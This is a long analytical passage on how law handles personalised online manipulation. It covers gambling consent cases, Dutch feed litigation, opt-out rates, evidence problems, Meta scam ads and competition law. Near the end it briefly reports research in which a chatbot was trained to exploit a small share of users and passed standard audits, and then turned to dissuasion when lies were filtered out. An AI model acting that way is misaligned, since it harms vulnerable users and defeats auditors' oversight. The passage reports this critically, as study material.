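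In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, the company asked its customers to consent again. They had to scroll through new terms and then a privacy notice, ticking two boxes after each. Because the company had recorded RTM as opted in, the last screen let him opt out or "continue with my current preferences", and he continued. He later said that if he had ticked the boxes, it would have been to make the material go away.

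### Two tests of consent

In January 2025 the High Court ruled that RTM had not validly consented. Mrs Justice Collins Rice thought the 2018 screens were good enough for the company to assume that most people who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But the company had to prove that RTM in particular had done so.

The judge reasoned that people may freely choose not to read a privacy notice, and that the law can hold them to that choice. But RTM skipped the notice to get on with gambling, and his clicks came from the same craving that the marketing then fed, so she held that he had not consented freely enough. She also accepted that he was "genuinely astounded" when he learned how much the company had done with his data. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) points out that she confined her decision to his circumstances and to that period, and recognised that the industry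 had since changed its practices.

The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision in April 2026. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is something a person does, such as ticking a box, and that courts must judge it objectively. A company must show that its request was clear, that it gave enough information and that customers could refuse without pressure. It does not have to prove what an individual customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

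His main practical argument was that no company could comply with the High Court's test. However good its screening, a company might fail to detect that a customer was addicted or being blackmailed. Legislators were unlikely to have wanted a rule that a careful company could break without knowing it. He also pointed out that the CJEU's rulings concern what a company told people and enabled them to do, not what those people were thinking.

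This argument is persuasive for a website that knows nothing about its visitors, but less so for a company that holds 500 data points on each of them. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had both accepted a middle position, in which a gambling problem could affect consent if the company knew or ought to have known about it. Warby rejected this as well, partly because a company would have to prove that it neither knew nor should have known. The court's definition of consent therefore protects vulnerable people less than the one the company had accepted.

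What the company knew may still matter under other rules. The GDPR requires companies to use data fairly, and Warby suggested that it might be unfair to use the data of someone the company knew, or should have known, was unable to choose freely. Sky Betting also conceded that a gambling company could not rely on its legitimate interests to market to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. These routes look more promising than consent as protection against personalised manipulation, because they depend on what the company's own data revealed. RTM's fairness claims are still undecided.

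RTM has also appealed, and in September 2026 the UK Supreme Court granted him permission in part. The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists whether consent has a subjective element among the issues he raised, but does not specify which of them the court will hear. EU courts are free to read the GDPR differently whatever the UK court decides. Warby thought the EU data protection authorities' joint guidelines as a whole favoured an objective test, but they also say that consent is not free where there is an "inability to exercise free will", which describes RTM fairly well.

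If the Court of Appeal's reading stands, consent will have much the same limitation as the average-consumer test. A court will ask whether a screen gave customers in general a fair choice, and the answer will apply even to a person with an unusual weakness. But the objective test applies to the screen that the particular customer saw, so if a company's software learned to show a confusing consent page only to people who give in to such pages, a court could still find that those people had not received clear information.

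The appeal also showed that cookie banners had little to do with the emails. Sky Betting gave evidence that it built customer profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and nobody showed that it had used cookie data to personalise the emails. RTM could have refused every cookie and received the same offers. A company that has dealt directly with a customer for years often doesn't need to track them across other sites to learn what works on them.

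Simple breaches of the cookie rules remain much easier to prove. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting for using advertising cookies without consent over seven weeks in early 2023. Decision Marketing reports that code on the site had allowed about 40 outside marketing cookies. The regulator found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers, but the lack of consent was enough for a reprimand.

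### A choice that would not last

In a Dutch case about feeds, Facebook and Instagram already offered a feed without profiling, as Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires. But it was hidden behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages, according to *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The profiled feed returned the next time they opened the app.

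The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, ahead of the Dutch general election on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court did not accept that users chose to return to the profiled feed by moving to another part of the app. The court added that making people repeat the same choice causes "choice fatigue" and also conflicts with Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces.

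The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it. Meta also had to make the unprofiled option easy to reach where it was hard to find, including on the Facebook home page and in the short-video sections of both services. If it did not comply within two weeks, it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although roughly 4% of users waited until mid-March while it dealt with bugs.

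By the time the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* in March 2026, Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, though it still disagreed and planned to contest the point in full proceedings. The court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, about half an hour of Meta's revenue at its 2025 rate. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly.

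Bits of Freedom won because its case hardly depended on predicting how people would behave. Anyone could select the chronological feed, close the app and reopen it to check whether the app had kept that choice. The judge did not have to consider how an average consumer would behave, identify a transactional decision or see evidence that the profiled feed had harmed anybody. The fault was also the same for every user, so one phone was enough to demonstrate it.

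The remedy is narrow, however. It applies only in the Netherlands, although the DSA is the same across the EU. On Instagram, a small downward arrow leads to the other feed, and the appeal court found this clear enough. It did not consider the features that people lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim about them. One of these features is easy access to messages, and losing it could put off many people who would prefer the other feed.

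Article 38 only stops a platform from using a profile to rank the unprofiled feed, so it does not prevent the platform from collecting data about people who choose that feed.

### Who says no

Consent is a circular protection against manipulation, because companies can manipulate people into giving it. A 2020 study by Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first page of the pop-up raised the consent rate by more than 20 percentage points.

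Personalisation could make consent a weaker protection. A contextual bandit rewarded for clicks on "accept" could choose a consent screen for each user as easily as it chooses a sales message. There is no public evidence that a large company does this. Even a screen that is the same for everyone tends to get agreement from people who are tired, hurried or eager to reach what is behind it, and these people may also be the most susceptible to other pressure.

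Suppose that the shop in the earlier example, with 4,000 susceptible customers among its 100,000, lets people switch off personalised offers. Of the 96,000 others, 30% do so, but only 10% of the susceptible group do. The overall opt-out rate is then:

(28,800 + 400) ÷ 100,000 = 29.2%

If the shop uses the tactic only on susceptible people who haven't opted out, regretted purchases fall from 800 to 720, a drop of a tenth, even though that opt-out rate would look healthy for a privacy control. To find out whether an opt-out protects people, a regulator needs to know who uses it as well as how many do.

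People who know they have a problem may instead be especially keen to get help. The phone users in the trial by Allcott and colleagues, for example, chose to limit their own screen time. RTM himself may have opted out of marketing when he first opened his account.

Defenders of consent can reply that most existing controls are badly designed and that better ones would work. Opt-out rates vary enormously, which gives this reply some support. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du (2020) studied AdChoices, an American scheme run by the advertising industry, in which people had to find a small icon and follow it to a separate page to opt out. Only 0.23% of advertising impressions went to people who had done so. The scheme stored the choice in a cookie, so anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their opt-out.

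In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The question appeared in a standard box with two equally prominent buttons, and the phone saved the answer. A year later the analytics company Flurry estimated that only about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, put the figure at nearly half of those who saw the question. Meta expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

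Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) tested consent notices on a German website. They estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party cookies if every option were off by default and people had to switch on each purpose separately.

The share of people who end up without tracking can be below 1% or above 99%. Views on privacy may well differ between countries and years, but not enough to explain such a large difference. Most of the gap must come from the default, the effort it takes to change it, and whether the choice lasts. This supports the argument that controls can work, but it also makes it hard to treat either a yes or a no as a considered decision, because someone who never changes the settings has told the company very little about what they want.

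Who designs the consent request also matters. On most websites, it is the company that would lose money if users refused. Apple, by contrast, wrote the question asking users whether an app could track them, and developers who wanted the data could not redesign it. Apple was hardly neutral, since it has its own advertising business, but it did not lose money each time someone refused another company's tracking.

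Much less is known about how often people switch to an unprofiled feed. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into this and other questions, so it evidently lacked good figures two years after the largest platforms had to start offering such a feed. Fabbri leaves open whether people will use the control that Bits of Freedom won for them. Low use would be hard to interpret anyway, since some people would keep the profiled feed out of habit and others because they like it. Someone who wants personalised cookery videos but no diet videos might also reject a chronological feed, because Article 38 does not require platforms to offer anything between the two.

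For people with a compulsion, the most useful choice may be one they can make in a calm moment and cannot easily undo. GAMSTOP, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, offers such a choice. People who register choose a period of at least six months, during which licensed gambling sites must refuse them and they cannot cancel. RTM's marketing preferences, by contrast, lasted three months and then changed, probably with a single tick.

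A lasting refusal also gives regulators a simple rule to enforce. In 2023 the Gambling Commission fined the bookmaker Paddy Power £490,000 for sending a promotional notification to customers who had excluded themselves from gambling. The regulator did not have to work out whether the message was manipulative or how those customers thought, because the company was not allowed to send it to them.

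## Proving what each user was shown and who chose it

The case against Paddy Power was easier to prove than most. Proof is much harder when a message is lawful for most people and the complaint is that software selected someone whom the message would exploit.

Suppose a subscription service lets software decide which customers get a longer path to cancellation, as Amazon staff once considered doing for Prime. A customer gives up halfway and complains to a regulator. An official opens an account and cancels it in two clicks.

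The official now has no single cancellation process to show a court. The customer may not be able to find the long version again, because the software has updated its estimates or because it is no longer late on a Friday night. A screenshot would help, but it would only show a tedious process, which many companies have. This one is suspicious because other customers had an easier way to cancel, and nobody can see that without comparing customers.

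The company can make that comparison from its logs, but these may be incomplete. A log might record that the customer saw template 14 without keeping a copy of the template, and a newer model may have replaced the one that selected it.

### When nobody meant to deceive

In *Deception by Design* (2020), the legal scholar Lauren Willis argued that such systems threaten to put deceptive businesses beyond the reach of American law. She wrote that algorithms that optimise only for profit will inevitably deceive customers where doing so is profitable, even if nobody designed them to.

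American law doesn't generally require proof of intent, but Willis points out that lawyers often rely on it because an internal document about tricking customers is powerful evidence. If software finds the trick, nobody writes such a document, and software may now write the page as well. *Deception at Scale* (2025) audited about 1,000 online shop components written by language models and found that deceptive designs were common. Asking the models to consider users' interests helped only slightly.

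Companies will still leave some evidence of this kind. The most damaging Amazon records described what managers did after tests showed that a clearer page reduced sign-ups. Managers can react the same way to a test of a page that software designed. Investigators may do better to look for evidence of what a company knew than for evidence of a plan to deceive.

Willis also doubts the usual ways of proving deception. A judge can look at an advertisement and imagine a reasonable consumer's reaction, or an expert can show it to test subjects and count how many it misleads. Both methods start from a particular advertisement. If software chose it for a narrow group, the expert has to recruit people who resemble that group without knowing what its members have in common. The expert also can't recreate the moment the software chose. Someone paid to look at a loan offer in an office may see through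 it, but might not have at home with an overdue bill.

There may also be too many versions to test. A shop that combines 12 headlines, 10 pictures, 8 offers and 6 layouts has 5,760 possible pages. Testing each on 200 people would take more than a million participants.

A regulator doesn't always need to test every version. In the Hungarian cable case, the CJEU held that misleading one customer can be enough for a breach, so a single misleading page could support a case in the EU. The number of versions mainly makes it harder to find that page and to show how many people a practice harmed.

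### Watching from outside

Investigators can see more than one version by creating test accounts, often called sock puppets, and comparing what they receive. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. One lingered on sad videos, and soon 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. The reporters controlled everything the account did, so they could be fairly sure what TikTok's software was responding to. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot.

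A test account can show how a system treats a new user with one strong habit. It will probably miss anything that depends on a detailed persuasion profile, because it has no ten-year purchase history and no record of running short of money before payday.

Companies can also recognise investigators. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. Uber showed these officials a version of the app with cars that didn't exist. It later said it would stop using the tool against local officials. Outside researchers in the United States face legal risks too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) discusses how laws against fraud and hacking can make it harder to measure what platforms do.

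Data donation relies on volunteers, rather than a bot, to share what they saw. In 2022 Mozilla published a study of more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed an extension that recorded their recommendations and gave them a button for rejecting videos. The button sent YouTube a "not interested" signal for some users, chosen at random, and did nothing for others. Mozilla ran this experiment on real accounts without YouTube's help, and found that the signal prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations.

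But people who install a research extension aren't typical, and someone in the middle of a gambling binge is unlikely to volunteer. In the earlier example of a shop with 4% susceptible users, even 200 random donors would include only about eight susceptible people. Researchers might learn from those eight that a few people see a different page, but they would learn little about how the software picks those people.

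Companies can also obstruct data donation. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension, saying they had broken its rules. In Europe, people can request their own data from a company, as RTM did from Sky Betting. One person's records can be very detailed, but they include no data on other customers for comparison.

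### What the Digital Services Act opens up

Article 39 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable repository of the advertisements they show. Each entry includes the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and the main criteria used to target any particular group. The entry must stay in the repository until a year after the advertisement last appeared.

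The repository preserves advertisements that would otherwise disappear, but it reveals much less about who saw them and why. If an advertiser asks to reach all adults in Spain and the platform's software then shows the advertisement mostly to people who are likely to panic, the entry could still give the audience as adults in Spain. Article 39 also doesn't cover notifications, the order of a feed or the pages of a shop that sells its own goods.

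A company can also remove problematic advertisements from a repository before regulators look at it. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta did this in Japan, where officials were searching its Ad Library for scams. Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to find fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Their documents referred to making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta later used the tactic in other countries, including in Europe.

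Meta replied that this is not misleading, because it removes the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Removing them benefits users, but if staff clean up the results of searches that regulators are likely to run, those results no longer fairly represent the rest of the platform.

Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed rules, in force since October 2025, give records of what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests as examples. A company can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose trade secrets. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failures in its advertising repository and in its treatment of researchers.

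Even complete records may not show that a tactic changed anyone's behaviour. If the shop in the earlier example shows its tactic to all 4,000 susceptible users and to nobody else, there are no similar people who didn't see it. A regulator could answer the question by having the shop withhold the tactic from a random half of them. Suppose that 5% of these users would make a purchase they regret anyway, and that the tactic raises this to 25%:

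2,000 × 25% = 500 regretted purchases with the tactic

2,000 × 5% = 100 without it

The regulator would need a measure of regret, such as refund requests or a survey. It wouldn't need to know why these people are susceptible, because the shop's software has already found them.

The DSA lets the Commission demand data and explanations of algorithms, but doesn't expressly let it order a new experiment. An experiment would also be awkward for a regulator, because it would mean letting a shop keep using a suspect tactic on 2,000 people, even though the shop was already using it on 4,000.

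The company would still control the system during the trial. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that while the 2020 election study was testing Facebook's feed, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking to reduce misinformation. Part of the study therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one.

### What enforcers need

Academics have built many tools that scan websites for manipulative designs, and often suggest that regulators could use them. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the EU about this idea. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a business, a non-governmental organisation and a policy-making body.

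The practitioners liked such tools for surveying a market and deciding where to look, but not for proving a case. A regulator has to show that a page breaks a particular legal provision, but most of the tools only identify types of dark pattern. The evidence also has to survive a challenge in court, so it needs a time stamp, which academic tools usually leave out, and a record of how the agency obtained it. Several interviewees distrusted language models because the models make mistakes and are hard to explain to a judge, although one consumer agency found that a model had spotted more possible dark patterns than its staff.

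Faster detection is also of limited use to an agency that can't pursue the suspects it already has. One official said regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". They pick a few targets, and in some countries they have to justify that choice to avoid accusations of singling out a company.

A scanner can record that a page displays "only 3 left", but it can't count the stock in the warehouse. To check, an agency has to question the company or inspect its premises without warning. Some businesses may block visits from government internet addresses. Interviewees also feared that companies would move their deceptions from the visible page to their own servers, where scanners can't detect them. Much personalisation already happens there, since the server selects which page to send and the scanner can record only that page.

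Nine interviews, arranged partly through personal contacts, can't show how common these views are. But they suggest that even with a better detector, most of the work of proving a personalised practice would remain.

### Scam advertisements at Meta

Even if an investigator obtains the records, they may show that several parties each made part of the decision. The best-documented example is fraud on Facebook and Instagram, which Jeff Horwitz described in November 2025 from internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the article.

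A fraudster writes the advertisement and pays to run it, but Meta's software plays a large part in determining who sees it. According to the documents, people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system is designed to match advertisements to users' interests. Meta estimated in 2024 that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which earned it about $7 billion a year.

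Another part of Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is a fraudster. Meta bans an advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. If 100 advertisers are each rated 90% likely to be fraudsters and the ratings are accurate, Meta lets about 90 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid wrongly banning about ten honest companies.

Meta makes suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win its advertising auctions, a measure it calls a penalty bid. This should reduce the number of scams people see, but it may not help those at greatest risk, because the auctions favour advertisements that a user is likely to respond to, as well as those with high bids. In the simplified example below, with invented numbers, a fraudster bids $2 per click. The bid's value in the auction is $2 multiplied by the user's chance of clicking, and the penalty halves that value. An honest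 competitor's bid is worth 3 cents for every user.

| User | Chance of clicking on the scam | Value of the fraudster's bid | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.5% | 1 cent | 0.5 cents |
| Curious | 2% | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Susceptible | 4% | 8 cents | 4 cents |

The penalty stops the scam from winning the auction for the curious user, but the scam still wins for the susceptible one. Whether Meta's penalties have this effect is unknown. Meta said that in tests after it introduced them, scam reports fell and its advertising revenue fell slightly, but those totals don't show which users stopped seeing the scams.

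Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". One of them projected that 10% of Meta's revenue in 2024 would come from scams and banned goods, an estimate Stone called "rough and overly-inclusive". He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes figures on how common scams are, so outsiders can't easily check such claims.

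The clearest evidence of the delivery system's role comes from Taiwan, which made Meta verify all its advertisers. According to the documents that Carrier Management covers, Meta's experiments found that fraudulent advertisements decreased in Taiwan but that its algorithms showed them to people in other countries instead. The fraudsters had chosen to advertise in several countries, and Meta's software set each country's share of the advertisements.

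Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that the company contributes to the "creation, optimization, and targeting of scam ads", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘A battle worth fighting’* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Meta said it would fight the case and had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year.

Rhode Island sued Meta in October, alleging that the company "knowingly and intentionally" used people's data to help advertisers target vulnerable consumers (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The allegation goes further than the documents in Horwitz's November article, which describe a system that treats a click as a sign of interest. The state will probably need internal records to show that Meta knew whom the system was finding and let it continue.

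Private plaintiffs have had less success. In June a federal judge threw out a suit against Meta over fraudsters' property advertisements (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*). Another judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Meta has also relied on Section 230 in a case about fake investment advertisements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). Three more users sued in September, alleging that Meta had actively helped to create, place and target crypto scams (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*).

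The European Commission can avoid much of the argument over who chose the victims, because the DSA makes Meta responsible for managing the risks of its service. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers and making it easier to report scams in bulk. None of these measures would directly change how Meta's software chooses who sees an advertisement. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

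### Making companies prove more

Natali Helberger and colleagues, who developed the theory of digital vulnerability, also proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that a company that personalises its sales practices would have to show that they are fair. In the cancellation example, the subscription service would have to explain who got the longer path and why, and missing logs would count against it. European law already places the burden on companies in some areas. Companies must prove that people consented to the use of their data, and authorities can require traders under the UCPD to provide evidence for their factual claims.

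The obvious objection to reversing the burden of proof is that a company can't prove that none of its 5,760 pages exploits anybody. A small shop that rents its software may not know how the software chooses what to show each user. Reversing the burden is also harder to justify when the penalty is a large fine than when a court only orders the company to stop.

A narrower shift in the burden of proof would avoid some of these problems. In EU discrimination cases, claimants first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer then has to prove that there was none. Similarly, a regulator could show that some customers got a longer path and gave up more often, and the company would then have to explain itself. The regulator would still need some data first. Judges would still have to decide what counts as fair, which is why Duivenvoorde thinks shifting the burden isn't enough.

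Philipp Hacker, another legal scholar, has proposed mandatory audits. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can see logs and tests that outsiders rarely can, and can keep trade secrets confidential. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and its software may change the week after the audit.

An audit can also miss targeted harm if it relies on standard tests. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to exploit 2% of its users, and it scored no worse on such tests than it had before the training. An auditor would have to compare how the system treats different groups, including groups that only the system has identified.

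Willis proposes that courts look at what customers believed instead of what each of them saw. If customers bought something while mistaken about an important fact, courts would presume that the business that profited had caused the mistake. The business could rebut this by showing that the false belief came from somewhere else. Alternatively, courts could treat profiting from customers' confusion as unfair, whatever caused it. In the Prime case, Amazon's own estimate of how many subscribers didn't know they were subscribers would have been strong evidence for the claim, however many versions of the page there were.

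Willis expects that companies would then build accurate beliefs into their systems, which she calls fair marketing by design. One way to write such a rule for software that chooses a message *a* for a user with data *x* is:

maximise E(profit | x, a), subject to P(false belief | x, a) ≤ 5%

The company could estimate the second term by asking a random sample of customers what they thought they had bought. The limit has to hold for each kind of user, because if it applied only to the average, a shop could mislead all of the 4% of its customers who are susceptible and still comply.

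Some people misunderstand even a clear page, so a court would have to decide how much confusion is normal. Customers who hope for a refund may also exaggerate their confusion. Hurwitz (2020), in *Designing a Pattern, Darkly*, argues for caution more generally, because the worst dark patterns almost certainly break existing consumer law and regulators should use it before anyone writes broader rules. This is only a limited objection to Willis, because her presumption is a way for courts to apply the existing prohibition and needs no new statute. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) also criticises laws that ban dark patterns as a category and favours addressing the ways online deception escapes legal redress.

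Willis leaves out manipulation that doesn't deceive, because people disagree about where it begins. Her presumption would not help the customer who gave up on cancelling, because that customer knew what the subscription was and what it cost. A system barred from creating false beliefs could also learn to rely more on pressure. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations in which their booking chatbot lied, it began talking users out of travelling.

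## Why competition law leaves much of it alone

Competition authorities can normally act against a single company only if it has market power, meaning that it could raise its prices or let its quality slip without losing many customers. This limits what they can do about manipulation, even though they can impose fines in the billions, which few consumer agencies can. More competition might itself reduce manipulation, since people who could easily go elsewhere would presumably leave a shop that panics them for one that doesn't.

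In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. Exclusionary abuse makes it harder for rivals to compete, as when a dominant search engine pushes competing services down its results. Exploitative abuse harms customers directly, for instance through unfair prices or contract terms. Akman notes in *A Critical Inquiry into 'Abuse' in EU Competition Law* that, beyond these two categories, there is much disagreement about what counts as an abuse.

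American competition law is narrower, and exploiting customers is not enough by itself to violate it. Day and Stemler (2020), in *Are Dark Patterns Anticompetitive?*, explain that a plaintiff typically has to show that a company excluded competitors by unreasonable means and that consumers suffered as a result. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that merely charging monopoly prices is lawful, because the hope of doing so encourages companies to innovate and take risks.

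### Power over one customer

Suppose the shop in the earlier example, with its 4,000 susceptible users, has 2% of its market. The European Commission considers dominance unlikely below a share of 40%, so Article 102 does not apply, even if the shop's customers regret many of their purchases. The shop's power over those 4,000 people comes from knowing what they fall for. They could easily buy elsewhere, but the tactic works by stopping them from looking at other shops.

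A lawyer could try to define the market more narrowly. Under guidelines that the US competition agencies issued in 2010, a market could be as narrow as a single customer where sellers negotiate prices individually. On that approach, each susceptible user might be a separate market, in which the shop is dominant for a few minutes at a time. But the guidelines dealt with mergers between suppliers, which might leave a buyer with no other supplier. The shop's users have plenty of alternatives. If a customer's failure to consider alternatives were enough to make a seller dominant, nearly every good salesperson would be dominant.

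Dominance can be hard to prove even against a very large company. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta had an illegal monopoly in personal social networking, finding that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

### When more sales count as a benefit

Even if the shop were dominant, an American plaintiff would have to show an anticompetitive effect, and courts have usually looked for higher prices or lower output. Manipulation tends to increase output. Day and Stemler report that courts have treated persuasion as a form of competition, sometimes even when it was misleading. They also report that the leading treatise calls an increase in output procompetitive, and by that measure the shop's 800 regretted purchases would count in its favour.

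Competition law is even harder to apply to free services. In the earlier video app example, better-chosen clips kept people watching for a third longer. The price stayed at zero, so by the same measure users appear to be better off.

Most American courts and scholars now accept that worse quality or less choice can also be an anticompetitive effect. But a plaintiff has to show that the loss of competition caused it, and it is hard to tell how much less manipulative a feed would have been if the platform had faced more rivals. Users' behaviour is ambiguous evidence. BEUC's *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2022) cites a survey taken after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. Of the British users polled, 24% had considered leaving Facebook but stayed, and only 6% had deactivated or deleted their accounts. BEUC takes this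 as a sign that people felt they had no realistic alternative, but some of them may have stayed because they didn't mind enough to leave.

### Exploitative abuse

Article 102 looks more promising, since it expressly covers "unfair" prices and trading conditions. The CJEU set out the main test for prices in *United Brands* (1978). An authority first asks whether the gap between the price and the cost of production is excessive. If so, it asks whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products.

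This test would miss most of the manipulation described so far, because someone who buys a coat in a panic may pay the same price as a contented customer. It could catch a very high personalised price, but the authority would have to decide what the right price was, and most authorities dislike acting as price regulators. They also expect high prices to attract new competitors, who will bring prices down. They therefore bring few of these cases, mostly over products such as medicines that patients cannot do without. The Commission's 2024 draft guidelines on Article 102 covered only exclusionary abuse, the subject of BEUC's *Guidelines on the Application of Article 102 TFEU to Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* (2024).

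The ban on unfair trading conditions is a better route, and two cases under it have come close to personalised manipulation. In 2019 Germany's Federal Cartel Office used the German equivalent of Article 102 to order Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless they freely agreed. Germany's highest civil court provisionally backed the order in 2020. The court objected that Facebook made users accept a more personalised service built on data from elsewhere and offered no less personalised one. In 2023 the CJEU confirmed that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company has broken data protection law. The case ended in October 2024, more than eight years after it began.

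In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. It held that Apple's rule was an unfair trading condition, and that it harmed users by making better offers harder to find as well as by making them pay more. This shows that Article 102 can cover interference with people's choices. But the rule was a written term that applied to every music app, so the Commission did not have to find out what any individual user had seen.

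Graef (2020), in *Consumer Sovereignty and Competition Law*, wants authorities to build on the ban on exploitative abuse. Graef argues that personalised exploitation by dominant companies does harm that data protection and consumer law cannot fully remedy, and that competition law should give more weight to consumers' freedom of choice. This would help with the second stage of a case, when an authority has to say what the abuse was, but it would not help the customers of companies that aren't dominant.

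China has dealt more directly with personalised pricing. Under its 2021 antitrust guidelines for platforms, a dominant platform may be abusing its position if it uses data on customers' ability to pay, preferences and habits to charge them different prices without good reason. But the authority must first prove that the platform is dominant.

### Hidden charges in a competitive market

Manipulation can happen where competition law doesn't apply. A more troubling argument is that competition can encourage it. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) predicted that "powerful economic incentives" would lead manufacturers to exploit consumers' irrational tendencies, consciously or not. If they are right, a company that refuses to exploit its customers' mistakes will lose sales to less scrupulous rivals and may have to copy them or close.

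The main evidence in a companion article by Hanson and Kysar is the cigarette industry's decades of sophisticated marketing. But a few large companies dominated the American cigarette market, so the example is better evidence that manipulation is profitable than that competition causes it.

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explain how exploitation can survive competition. One of their examples is printers, whose ink can cost ten times as much as the machine over its lifetime. In a survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Gabaix and Laibson use the example of a hotel to show why a rival might not win these customers by advertising cheap ink.

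Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to supply. The typical guest also spends $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, but does not think about them when booking. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, and the hotel breaks even. A rival opens with rooms at $100 and free extras, and warns everyone about the first hotel's charges. Guests who heed the warning can avoid the extras for $10 in money and trouble, say by taking a taxi instead of paying to park.

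| | Hotel with hidden charges | Honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Guest who overlooks the extras | $80 + $20 = $100 | $100 |
| Guest who knows about them | $80 + $10 = $90 | $100 |

The honest rival's warning teaches guests how to get a cheap room at the first hotel, so the rival gains nothing by giving it. The first hotel doesn't want to educate its guests either, because it loses $20 on each one who learns to avoid the extras. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. It persists even when advertising is free and there are many competitors. The outcome is also wasteful, because informed guests go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid services that cost nothing to provide.

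### When honesty pays

The result depends on how many people are unaware. As guests learn to avoid the extras, the first hotel earns less from them and has to raise its room price. If a share *α* of its guests still overlook the extras, it breaks even at:

room price = $100 − $20 × α

An informed guest pays that price plus $10 of trouble, which is less than the honest rival's $100 only if *α* is above one half. If three quarters of guests are unaware, the room costs $85 and an informed guest's total is $95, so the honest rival still can't win informed guests. If only a quarter are unaware, the room costs $95 and the informed guest's total is $105. The honest rival can then win informed guests, which gives it a reason to inform more guests.

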